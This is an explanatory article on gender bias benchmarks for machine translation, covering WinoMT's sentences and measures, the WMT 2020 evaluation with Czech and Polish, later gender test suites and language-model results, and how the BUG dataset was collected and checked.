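# Gabriel Stanovsky's gender bias evaluations after WinoMT: the WMT 2020 study and the BUG dataset

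## WinoMT, the test that both studies extend

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, an automatic test of whether a machine translation system chooses a person's grammatical gender from the context of the sentence or from a stereotype about the person's job. Grammatical gender is the masculine, feminine or neuter class that a language marks on nouns and on the words that agree with them.

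Gabriel Stanovsky, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on natural language processing, has since extended the test twice with other colleagues. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) applies it to systems submitted to a yearly translation competition and adds Czech and Polish. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) replaces the test's sentences with BUG, a collection of about 108,000 sentences from real English text. Both studies use WinoMT's scoring method and share some of its weaknesses.

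### The problem in one sentence

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the English noun "doctor" carries no gender, but a Spanish translation must use either "el doctor" or "la doctora". The pronoun "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman, and a correct translation begins "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera". Linguists use the term coreference for this relation between two expressions that refer to the same person.

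A system that ignores the pronoun and writes "el doctor" changes the meaning of the sentence. A Spanish reader cannot notice, because "her" becomes "le", which is the same for men and women. The English does not give the nurse's gender, so "la enfermera" is a guess. WinoMT does not score that guess, because it scores only the person the pronoun refers to.

### Where the sentences come from

WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, which Stanovsky and colleagues took from two test suites (sets of sentences that test one specific ability of a system). Two groups wrote the suites independently in 2018 to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person.

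The smaller suite, Winogender, comes from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). It covers 60 occupations, with two hand-written templates for each. In one template the pronoun refers to the worker, and in the other it refers to a second person. For example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she knew it was too late", or even though "she was already dead", and only the ending shows whether "she" is the paramedic or the passenger. Each template comes with "he", "she" and "they", and with the second person either named by a role ("the passenger") or left as "someone", which gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. People find them easy, and 94.9% of the answers that Rudinger and colleagues collected from online workers matched the intended one.

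Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, the larger suite, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two workers from a list of 40 occupations. A typical example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." If the ending is "because he had good credentials" instead, "he" is probably the secretary. Other sentences are easier because grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues found that three coreference systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the right answer fitted the gender stereotype.

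The labels also come from WinoBias. A sentence is stereotypical if its pronoun matches the majority gender of the profession in US labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical otherwise. In the figures that Zhao and colleagues used, women were 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries, so the sentence about the overwhelmed physician is stereotypical and the one about the well-qualified secretary is anti-stereotypical. Some majorities are much smaller. Women were 48% of salespeople and 52% of editors, so "she" is anti-stereotypical for a salesperson but stereotypical for an editor. Women were also 61% of accountants, so an accountant called "he" counts as anti-stereotypical, regardless of how most people picture accountants. The same US-based labels apply whether the system translates into German or Arabic.

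Just over 1,820 sentences in the joined set have a masculine pronoun, about as many have a feminine one, and 240 have "they". *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) lists 1,584 stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 720 with neither label. The total of labelled sentences matches the number from WinoBias, and the other 720 match the size of Winogender. Any score that compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences therefore appears to use only sentences from WinoBias.

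### How the test works

1. The system under test translates all the sentences into a language with grammatical gender.
2. An alignment program, fast_align, matches the English words to the words of the translation. This locates the profession, for example by pairing "the doctor" with "el doctor".
3. A second program reads the gender of the translated profession. This is morphological analysis, the automatic reading of a word's form for its grammatical features. Stanovsky and colleagues used existing analysers for most languages. For Arabic they looked for a single letter, the *ta marbuta*, that marks feminine nouns.
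4. A script compares that gender with the one the English pronoun requires.

WinoMT needs no human translations for comparison, because the English pronoun already determines the right answer. The test is therefore easy to run on a new system, and fairly easy to extend to a new language if a good analyser exists. However, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out, WinoMT cannot measure general translation quality. The usual automatic score, BLEU, counts the words that a translation shares with a human one, which WinoMT does not have. A clumsy translation passes if the profession has the right gender. The test also counts a translation as an error when the tools cannot detect a gender, so a good translation can fail.

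### The three measures

Gender accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translated profession has the gender that the English pronoun requires.

The gender gap, ΔG, is a system's F1 score on masculine entities minus its F1 score on feminine ones. A positive ΔG means that the system does better on masculine entities. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R). For masculine entities, recall is the share of the men in the test whom the system translated as men, and precision is the share of the people it translated as men who were men.

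The stereotype gap, ΔS, is a system's score on stereotypical sentences minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones. A positive ΔS means the system does better when the gender in the sentence matches the stereotype.

A small example shows why the test needs all three measures. Suppose a test has 100 masculine and 100 feminine sentences, half of each stereotypical, and a translator always uses the masculine. It gets all the masculine sentences right and all the feminine ones wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Masculine recall is 100% and masculine precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG is 66.7. But half of the stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical ones are masculine, so the translator scores 50% on both, and ΔS is 0.

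Another translator ignores the pronoun and always follows the stereotype. It gets every stereotypical sentence right and every anti-stereotypical one wrong, so its accuracy is again 50 and its ΔS is 100. Its errors fall equally on men and women, so ΔG is 0. The table also includes a translator that picks a gender at random, with its expected scores, and one that always follows the pronoun.

| Translator | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
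|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks at random | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always obeys the pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 |

No single number is enough to measure bias. Accuracy does not distinguish the first three translators, each gap misses one kind of bias entirely, and a translator that only guesses can have two gaps of zero.

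The papers describe ΔS differently. Stanovsky and colleagues define it as a difference in F1. Kocmi and colleagues call it a difference in F1 in their text but a difference in accuracy in the caption to their results, and Levy and colleagues write "difference in accuracy (F1 score)". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) uses accuracy. The ΔS values from 2019 also appear to be differences in accuracy. A chart in the published paper by Stanovsky and colleagues puts Google Translate's accuracy into Hebrew at 76% on stereotypical sentences and 38% on anti-stereotypical ones, a difference of 38 points, and the printed ΔS is 37.8. The same subtraction comes within a point of the printed value in the other seven languages. Choosing between F1 and accuracy makes no difference for the translators in the table.

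### What the test found in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested six systems. Four were commercial (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN). These translated into Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German, except that Amazon did not offer Ukrainian. The other two were academic models, one for French and one for German. ΔS was positive for every combination of system and language. ΔG was also positive for every combination except Microsoft's German, where it was zero.

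The systems failed in different ways. Google Translate into Hebrew had an accuracy of 53.7, a ΔG of 7.9 and a ΔS of 37.8, so it performed fairly evenly on men and women but much better on stereotypical roles than on non-stereotypical ones. SYSTRAN into Arabic behaved more like a translator that always uses the masculine, with an accuracy of 47.0, a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of only 5.3. Microsoft's translations into German had the highest accuracy, 74.1, but still had a ΔS of 30.2. These scores describe the products as they were in 2019 and now matter mostly as a baseline.

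Stanovsky and colleagues also tested whether stereotyped adjectives could offset stereotypes about professions. They added "pretty" before each profession noun that referred to a woman and "handsome" before each one that referred to a man. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. In one sentence, it had translated a baker referred to as "she" as "el panadero", a male baker, but it translated "pretty baker" as "la panadera bonita". So the system could produce the feminine noun, but the pronoun had not been enough to trigger it. The method is not a practical fix, because whoever adds the adjective must already know who the pronoun refers to.

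All these scores depend on the software that identifies the genders, so Stanovsky and colleagues checked it against people. They sampled 100 translations for each system and language and asked two native speakers to mark the gender of the profession. The software agreed with the human annotations 87% of the time on average, and more than 85% for every system and language. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, 90% of the time.

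Some of the remaining errors are systematic, however. Without vowel marks, Hebrew spells the male and the female "baker" identically, and the shortened article *l'* in French and Italian does not show the gender of the noun after it. Stanovsky and colleagues also list professions with only one form, such as Spanish "sastre" (tailor), which has no feminine. A system that uses the only available word for a female tailor may still be marked wrong. Such errors can widen ΔG, whereas random misreadings would tend to shrink it.

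### WinoMT since then

Researchers still use the test. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) ran it on three seven-billion-parameter language models that translated into Italian. The best was TowerInstruct, a version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned for translation. It scored 75.9% on stereotypical sentences and 49.7% on anti-stereotypical ones.

Manna and colleagues also use a stricter measure, minimal pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the system correctly translates both of two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". A system that always uses the masculine scores 0%, as does one that always follows the stereotype, while random choice would score 25%. TowerInstruct's ordinary accuracy was 58.6%, but its minimal pair accuracy was 36.7%, so many of its correct answers did not depend on the pronoun. This is a more direct test of whether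 the pronoun affects the translation than any of the three original measures, but it does not show whether a system that ignores the pronoun is defaulting to the masculine or following the stereotype.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the models are small, so these results are a poor guide to the best current systems. There is some evidence that newer models do better. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT, and reports both gaps close to zero for systems that transcribe the speech and then translate the text with Tower+, a later model in the Tower family.

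### Limits of the test

Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged WinoMT's main weaknesses. Its sentences are synthetic, which gives the experimenter control but may also introduce artificial biases, and a system could behave differently on the text people actually translate. The set is also small enough to overfit, so a developer could tune a system to handle these few thousand sentences without changing its behaviour elsewhere. They wanted examples "in the wild", marked with the correct gender, and in the conference talk on the paper they listed a large-scale collection of natural sentences as future work, which BUG later provided.

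Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can demonstrate gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, and Zhao and colleagues gave the same warning about WinoBias. WinoMT combines both sets of sentences, so a good score on it does not prove that a system is free of gender bias.

In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typing errors in the 120 Winogender templates, along with pairs that break the suite's own rules. The two templates of a pair should be identical up to the pronoun, but in one pair the counselor discloses something to the patient in the first template and the patient discloses something to the counselor in the second. The pronoun refers to the first-named person both times, so a system can get both right by always picking the first noun. Another 17% of the templates need rewording before they work with singular "they".

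The pronouns are also unevenly distributed across grammatical roles. The pronoun is a subject ("he", "she") in 89 templates, a possessive in 27 and an object ("him", "her") in only 4, yet Winogender treats them all as equivalent. Gautam and colleagues wrote a repaired and larger suite, WinoPron, with 120 templates for each role. Nine coreference models scored about 10 F1 points lower on it, on average, than on Winogender. Part of that drop comes from the added object pronouns, which were harder for every model, so the drop does not measure the effect of Winogender's faults alone.

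None of these studies measured how much the faults change translation scores. Fewer than one in five of WinoMT's sentences come from Winogender, which limits the effect on accuracy and ΔG. If ΔS is calculated only from the WinoBias sentences, the broken templates do not affect it, although Gautam and colleagues note that WinoBias also lumps the grammatical roles together.

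## The evaluation of translation systems at WMT 2020

WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit systems and the organisers compare them on common test sets. In 2020, Kocmi and colleagues ran WinoMT on 19 systems submitted to the conference's news translation task. They also tested four commercial online services, which appear in the results only as online-a, online-b, online-g and online-z. Each system translated from English into one or more of Czech, German, Polish and Russian. Only six covered all four languages, so the study has 47 sets of scores: 12 for Czech, 13 for German, 14 for Polish and 8 for Russian.

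### Detecting gender in Czech and Polish

The study added Czech and Polish to WinoMT, which already covered German and Russian. Kocmi and colleagues first tried the 2019 method of automatic alignment and morphological analysis, but it failed to assign a gender to 10–15% of the sentences. Kocmi and Limisiewicz, native speakers of Czech and Polish, therefore wrote lists of the most common translations of each profession in every grammatical case.

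The lists work because Czech and Polish nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, and the endings usually differ between men and women. The Czech word for a male boss, *šéf*, becomes *šéfa* or *šéfovi*, while the feminine *šéfka* becomes *šéfku* or *šéfkou*. The script first looks for the translated word in the list, and uses a morphological tool (MorphoDiTa for Czech, a spaCy model for Polish) only if the word is missing or could be either gender, like *pokladní* (cashier). The lists settled all but 284 of 46,656 Czech translations and all but 1,533 of 47,267 Polish ones. The tools did much worse on the remaining cases. They were right in 64.3% of the Czech cases and agreed with human annotators in 78.7% of a sample of 300 Polish ones.

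Kocmi and colleagues dropped the sentences with "they", because professions have no neutral form in Czech or Polish. They also excluded "advisee" and "mover" in both languages, and "guest" in Czech. That left 3,418 sentences for Czech and 3,136 for Polish. They do not explain why Polish lost more sentences despite having fewer excluded professions.

Some Czech words, such as *vedoucí* (supervisor), have the same form for a man and a woman, and the script counts them as correct whatever the pronoun. This is fair to the systems, but it raises accuracy and shrinks both gaps by an unknown amount. In the 2019 languages, a word with only one form could count as an error, so comparisons with them slightly favor Czech.

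To check the script, two native speakers of each language marked the gender in 300 translations, and a third settled disagreements. The script was right 96.3% of the time in Czech and 98.8% in Polish, compared with an average of 87% in the 2019 study. The annotators agreed with each other 96.3% of the time in Czech and 98.6% in Polish, so the script was about as reliable as a person on this sample.

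### Undetected genders and the Russian scores

As in 2019, a sentence counts as an error if the script finds no gender. Kocmi and colleagues considered leaving such sentences out, but then each system would have been tested on a different set of sentences. The choice hardly matters in Czech, German and Polish, where the script missed fewer than 2% of genders. Many of the misses were caused by mistranslations, such as "hairdresser" translated as "hair salon".

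In Russian, which had no word lists, the script found no gender in about 13% of sentences, and every system scored below 50%. If these sentences were about 13% of each system's output, most of the eight systems would still score below 50% without them, so the missing genders do not fully explain the low scores. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), the parser labelled Russian masculine forms as neutral. If it also did this in 2020, some correct translations of men counted as errors, which would have lowered the scores too. The Russian scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing Russian systems with each other.

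### Masculine defaults and stereotypes

The table shows the most accurate system in each language and four others for contrast.

| System | Language | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-DocTransformer | Czech | 83.6 | 2.2 | 22.7 |
| CUNI-Transformer | Czech | 78.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| eTranslation | Czech | 70.9 | 11.0 | 34.5 |
| OPPO | German | 75.9 | −1.9 | 16.9 |
| zlabs-nlp | German | 71.9 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
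| SRPOL | Polish | 71.2 | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| zlabs-nlp | Polish | 46.1 | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| online-g | Russian | 47.7 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

ΔS was positive in all 47 sets of scores, and ΔG in all but one, OPPO's German.

CUNI-DocTransformer, from Charles University in Prague, had the highest accuracy in the study. (Czech also scored highest when Levy and colleagues tested translation on BUG.) It did almost equally well on men and women, but its ΔS was still 22.7. If its accuracy on the sentences with stereotype labels was close to its overall accuracy, it got about 95% of the stereotypical ones right and 72% of the anti-stereotypical ones. Its developers trained it on whole documents, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may have helped it to resolve coreference. WinoMT's sentences stand alone, so any benefit must have come from what the system learned in training. CUNI-Transformer, from the same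 university, scored 5.6 points lower, but the comparison was not controlled.

The Polish system from zlabs-nlp had the smallest ΔS in the study and also the largest ΔG. It behaved much like a translator that always uses masculine forms, so its small ΔS does not show that it was fair. The same team's German system had a small ΔS and ΔG and an accuracy of 71.9%, so a team's result in one language does not reliably predict its result in another.

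Kocmi and colleagues found that an online grammatical dictionary of Polish gives no feminine form for 16 words in the test, including "driver", "engineer", "mechanic", "surgeon" and "veterinarian". A translator can still show that the person is a woman by putting *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, and the script accepts this. One system wrote "Pani weterynarz" for a female veterinarian. But systems gave these words the correct feminine gender only 1.5% of the time.

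These failures may not all be bias, since the feminine forms are rare in Polish generally. The failures may partly explain why ΔG is larger in Polish than in Czech for every system that translates into both except online-g, eight of the nine. SRPOL's ΔG, for example, is 12.0 in Polish and 3.4 in Czech. The missing forms can also increase ΔS, because a sentence about a female driver or mechanic counts as anti-stereotypical.

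### Do better systems rely more on stereotypes?

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that as translation quality increases, systems make fewer errors overall but rely more often on stereotypes. They base this on correlations across all the systems and languages, using BLEU to measure quality.

| | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | −0.85 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| ΔG | | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| ΔS | | | 0.21 |

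The first half of the conclusion is well supported, because systems with higher BLEU scores were more accurate on gender and treated men and women more evenly. The support for the second half is much weaker. The correlation between ΔS and BLEU is only 0.21, below the roughly 0.29 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 47 data points.

The correlation of 0.58 between ΔS and accuracy is stronger, but it pools four languages that differ in both measures. Russian, for example, has low accuracy and low ΔS. Within single languages, the printed scores give correlations of 0.81 for Polish, 0.59 for Czech, 0.50 for Russian and 0.23 for German. Even these correlations depend heavily on a few weak systems. Without the weakest German system, which had an accuracy of 49.5% and a ΔS of 5.9, the German correlation becomes −0.48.

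In Czech, ΔS seems to rise and then fall as accuracy increases. It is 16.3 for the weakest system, which has an accuracy of 49.9%, and reaches 34.5 for eTranslation, which has an accuracy of 70.9%. It then drops to 24.3 and 22.7 for the two most accurate systems.

This shape has a plausible explanation. A system that makes almost everyone masculine has a small ΔS. If it starts to use feminine forms mainly for nurses and secretaries, its accuracy and its ΔS rise together. Once it gets most stereotypical sentences right, further gains have to come mainly from the anti-stereotypical ones, and ΔS falls. It must eventually fall as accuracy approaches 100%, because with equal numbers of both kinds of sentence and an accuracy above 50%, ΔS cannot be more than 2 × (100 − accuracy). That limit is 40 points at 80% accuracy and 10 points at 95%. So better systems may rely more on stereotypes up to a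 point, but the best Czech systems of 2020 seem to have been past it.

### The role of training data

Kocmi and colleagues blame the stereotyping mainly on training data, which usually contain more people in stereotypical jobs than in anti-stereotypical ones. They did not test this, but two of them later did, with other colleagues. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared the frequency of gendered words with another possible cause, how models split words.

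Translation models break rarer words into several pieces, called tokens. A feminine form such as Spanish "doctora" often needs more tokens than the masculine, which might make a model more likely to produce the masculine. Iluz and colleagues examined 40 professions in two models that translated into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Feminine and anti-stereotypical forms did take more tokens, but they were also rarer. In a sample of OPUS, the collection that supplied one model's training data, masculine forms of the German profession names outnumbered feminine ones by more than nine to one. After accounting for frequency, they found no significant relationship between the number of tokens and translation accuracy in any of the three languages. With only 40 professions, they could have missed a small effect.

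They then changed the training data. They took OpusMT, one of the two models, and trained it further on short sentences of the form "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]", in equal numbers. This training changed only the embedding layer, which holds the numbers that represent each token. Iluz and colleagues report these scores before and after:

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
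| Gender accuracy | 62.2 → 67.1 | 56.3 → 58.9 | 52.1 → 54.0 |
| ΔG | 9.6 → −2.9 | 16.4 → 10.9 | 12.3 → 7.8 |
| ΔS | 12.5 → 21.5 | 16.7 → 20.0 | 40.4 → 35.1 |
| BLEU | 31.4 → 31.3 | 42.8 → 42.0 | 36.0 → 35.8 |

Adding the gendered profession names to the model's vocabulary, so that it no longer split them, brought little further benefit and lowered BLEU.

This is good evidence that the balance of the training data affects the masculine default. It is weaker evidence for the claim about stereotypes, because ΔS rose in German and Spanish. ΔS may not have fallen everywhere because the new sentences mention only one person, so a model can learn feminine forms from them but not how to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The sentences also used WinoMT's own professions, so the gains might be smaller for other professions.

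### Gender tests at later WMT conferences

Kocmi and colleagues hoped that their evaluation would become a standard measure for machine translation. Researchers still use WinoMT, but WMT continues to rely on outside groups for tests of this kind. The organisers describe the test suites as an "unshared task", in which every participant does something different (WMT, 2025). For example, a group sends in English sentences, the competing teams translate them along with the main test set, and the group evaluates the translations by its own method. The 2025 round of test suites was the seventh in a row.

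Gender tests at recent conferences measure different things from WinoMT. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024) used literary dialogue in which descriptions of the characters and how they speak appear between the spoken lines. Stereotypes in those descriptions significantly affected the gender that systems used within the dialogue. At WMT 2025, *GAMBIT+* (2025) tested the automatic metrics that rate translations without a human reference. It pairs masculine and feminine versions of the same translation in 33 language pairs, and an unbiased metric should give both versions nearly equal scores.

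*GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) examines the gender of the writer, using 1,000 Amazon reviews, most of which don't indicate whether the reviewer is a man or a woman. Russian and Serbian often require a masculine or feminine form for the writer, even in a sentence like "I am happy that I bought this". The score ranges from −100, if every review has a feminine writer, to 100, if every writer is masculine.

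The average was 33.8 across 40 Russian systems and 39.0 across 35 Serbian ones. Most systems used masculine forms for the writer more often than feminine ones, and none clearly favoured feminine forms. Seven systems in each language scored between −10 and 10, which Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski count as balanced. But these overall scores hide strong stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.7 overall in Russian, but −77 for baby products and 77 for video games. The same problem arises when ΔG is zero and ΔS is large, although in this evaluation there is usually no right answer.

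WMT (2026) called for test suites for the eighth year and let participants choose any language pair and write their own prompts. Gender results from that conference, held in Budapest in late October, were not easy to find in early December 2026.

### Language models on WinoMT and its adaptations

Most of the systems at WMT 2020 were dedicated translation models. Large language models now lead in general translation quality, but they have not clearly improved on WinoMT. Manna and colleagues compared three large language models with three older translation models on translation from English into Italian. The figures are percentages, and the last column is minimal pair accuracy.

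| Model | Men | Women | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Both pronouns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 75.9 | 49.7 | 36.7 |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 55.7 | 34.2 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 38.5 |

TowerInstruct, the best of the language models, was still slightly behind mBART on most measures. Its developers made it by training TowerBase to follow translation instructions. This training cut the difference between men and women from 55.8 points to 20.9, but the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences only from 28.6 to 26.2. As with OpusMT, the masculine default fell much more than the stereotyping.

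In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested newer models on a Basque adaptation of WinoMT. Fifteen systems translated its 1,827 sentences into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated the sentences into French. Because Basque pronouns have no gender, the sentences do not show whether the person is a man or a woman. The adaptation therefore measures which gender a system chooses without a cue, not whether it would follow one.

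Every system, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, favoured masculine forms. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque employment figures, yet the average result into Spanish was roughly 85% masculine. Nurses were the main exception. In Spanish, GPT-5's choices followed the employment figures most closely, with a correlation of 0.49, against 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Murillo and colleagues treat a high correlation as closeness to reality. That is reasonable when a sentence gives no other information, but on WinoMT a system loses marks for following employment figures when a pronoun contradicts them.

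*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (June 2026) used another test, MT-GenEval, in which the gender cue for some sentences appears only in the preceding sentence. Accuracy on these sentences rose from 47.0% without the preceding sentence to 67.5% with the whole paragraph, and to 72.9% with explicit instructions. When the cue was in the sentence itself, as in WinoMT, accuracy averaged 59.2%, and restating the person's gender raised it to only 65.2%.

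These figures use a strict score that requires the translation to contain a word of the correct gender. MT-GenEval's official score requires only that the translation contain no word of the wrong gender, so an empty translation gets full marks. WinoMT avoids that problem by counting undetected genders as errors.

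## How the BUG sentences were collected and checked

Levy and colleagues built BUG to supply the real text that Stanovsky's WinoMT team had wanted. They argue that template sentences differ from the text on which models are trained, and that a model that meets an unfamiliar construction may fall back on general patterns in its training data, such as doctors usually being men. They add that a few thousand templates are enough to diagnose a bias but too few to remove it through training.

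Some collections of natural sentences existed before BUG. GAP, which Webster and colleagues took from Wikipedia in 2018, has 4,454 examples, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. It has no stereotype labels, so it can be used to measure ΔG but not ΔS.

### Searching for grammatical patterns

Levy and colleagues derived 14 grammatical patterns from the sentences of Winogender and WinoBias. Each pattern links a profession to a pronoun in a way that suggests both refer to the same person.

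One pattern finds phrases like an officer "who distinguished himself". It has three parts:

1. a noun ("officer") with a relative clause attached to it
2. the verb of that clause ("distinguished")
3. "himself" or "herself" as the verb's direct object.

The noun and the verb can be any words, so the pattern would also match "a dancer who injured herself during rehearsals".

Ordinary search engines cannot look for grammatical relations, so Levy and colleagues used SPIKE, which Shlain, Taub-Tabib and colleagues developed for this purpose (*Syntactic Search by Example*, 2020). A parser turns every sentence in a collection into a graph, with words as the nodes and grammatical relations as the labelled links. The user types an example sentence and marks the words that matter. SPIKE converts the marked words and their links into a small graph and returns every sentence whose graph contains it. At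 each position, the user can require an exact word, require a part of speech or allow any word. For example, a query based on "They wanted to go home" can find "It was a place she decided to call her home", because "home" has the same grammatical role in both.

SPIKE returns any sentence that fits the query graph, including ones the user did not mean to find. Shlain and colleagues show this with a search for people who obtained a degree from a university. The first results were poor because the graph left out the word "from".

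Levy and colleagues ran their patterns on Wikipedia, on PubMed abstracts (summaries of biomedical papers) and on a collection of Covid-19 research papers. Relative to its size, Wikipedia produced six times as many sentences as PubMed and four times as many as the Covid-19 papers.

### Professions and stereotype labels

The patterns also matched nouns that don't refer to people, such as "COVID-19", and nouns that reveal the person's gender, such as "princess" and "father". To remove both, Levy and colleagues kept only sentences whose noun was on a list of 183 professions. Not every noun on the list is a profession, since the sentences in BUG include students, patients and children.

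The pronoun then determines the person's gender and, as in WinoBias, US job figures determine the stereotype label. For example, Levy and colleagues report that 76% of cops are men, so a sentence that refers to a cop as "she" is anti-stereotypical. A third label, neutral, covers sentences with no stereotype either way.

Levy and colleagues attribute the job figures to the 2015 US census, but the file they link to, jonavery's *U.S. Incomes By Occupation And Gender*, contains data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation* lists 569,000 men among 655,000 police and sheriff's patrol officers in 2015, which is 87%, not 76%. Both figures give "cop" the same label, but a discrepancy of that size could change the label of a more evenly divided job, such as pharmacist, which has 98,000 men and 108,000 women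 in the same table. Levy and colleagues do not say how large a majority must be before a profession stops being neutral.

### What the collection contains

| | Total | Masculine | Feminine | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BUG | 108,419 | 82,270 | 26,149 | 54,009 | 29,877 | 24,533 |
| From Wikipedia | 80,045 | 63,677 | 16,368 | 48,909 | 25,529 | 5,607 |
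| From PubMed abstracts | 24,307 | 16,021 | 8,286 | 4,099 | 3,665 | 16,543 |
| From Covid-19 papers | 4,067 | 2,572 | 1,495 | 1,001 | 683 | 2,383 |
| Balanced BUG | 25,844 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 0 |
| Gold BUG | 1,720 | 1,337 | 383 | 865 | 420 | 435 |

BUG has about three masculine pronouns for every feminine one, and nearly twice as many stereotypical sentences as anti-stereotypical ones. Levy and colleagues expected these imbalances in real text. But the excess of masculine pronouns makes accuracy alone a poor measure, because a translator that always used the masculine would score 76% on the full set.

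The medical sources contribute little to ΔS. About two thirds of the PubMed sentences are neutral, compared with 7% of those from Wikipedia, so 89% of the sentences that count towards ΔS come from Wikipedia. The word "patient" probably accounts for much of the difference in neutral sentences, since it is not a job and has no employment figures. Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, note that "patient" and "doctor" are over-represented in BUG.

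BUG's sentences are longer and more varied than WinoMT's. They average 30.6 words, compared with 14.3, and contain 110,544 different words, compared with 1,868. The difference in vocabulary is partly due to size, because BUG has about 28 times as many sentences. But GAP, which is also natural text, is only slightly larger than WinoMT and has 31,834 different words, so natural text is more varied even at a similar scale.

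More than a third of BUG's sentences have at least two pronouns, which makes it harder to tell whom each pronoun refers to. But Lior and Stanovsky observe that a BUG sentence usually mentions only one person, while a WinoMT sentence usually mentions two people the pronoun could refer to. Every BUG sentence fits one of 14 patterns, so the dataset is not a random sample of English.

### The two subsets and the released files

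Balanced BUG is a random selection with equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences, and equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. It is meant for more controlled comparisons, in which always using the masculine brings no advantage. The totals do not show whether the stereotypical half is evenly split between masculine and feminine sentences. If it is not, a masculine default would also affect ΔS.

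Gold BUG contains the sentences that people checked. It is small enough to inspect and serves as a held-out test for models trained on other parts of BUG. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) chose it to test translation into Catalan and Spanish because it is more realistic than WinoMT.

The downloadable files differ slightly from those described in the paper. Levy (2021), in *A Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, lists 105,687 sentences in the full set, 1,717 in Gold BUG and 25,504 in Balanced BUG, and attributes the changes to improvements and bug fixes made after submission. The earlier version is still available for reproducing the paper's results.

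### How accurate the labels are

Levy and colleagues drew about 1,700 sentences at random, covering every pattern and source. They asked 17 people proficient in English whether the gender BUG gave the person in each sentence matched their own reading. It did in 85% of cases. If that rate holds across the collection, BUG assigns a gender that the text does not support in about 16,000 of its 108,419 sentences.

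Two annotators also judged the same 200 sentences and agreed on 95.5% of them. Their kappa, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 when perfect, was 0.73. It is lower than the raw agreement because most sentences are correct, so two people who usually answer "correct" will often agree by chance.

To find out what goes wrong, Levy and colleagues examined 30 errors from a sample of 200 sentences:

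| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a noun decides who the pronoun is | 67% | A physician respects "her autonomy", meaning the patient's |
| The sentence is ambiguous | 23% | A ship's captain orders "her crew" to abandon ship |
| A double pronoun covers both genders | 7% | A student reflects on "his/her" learning |
| The pronoun is inside a quotation | 3% | A person posts a comment about what "he" says |

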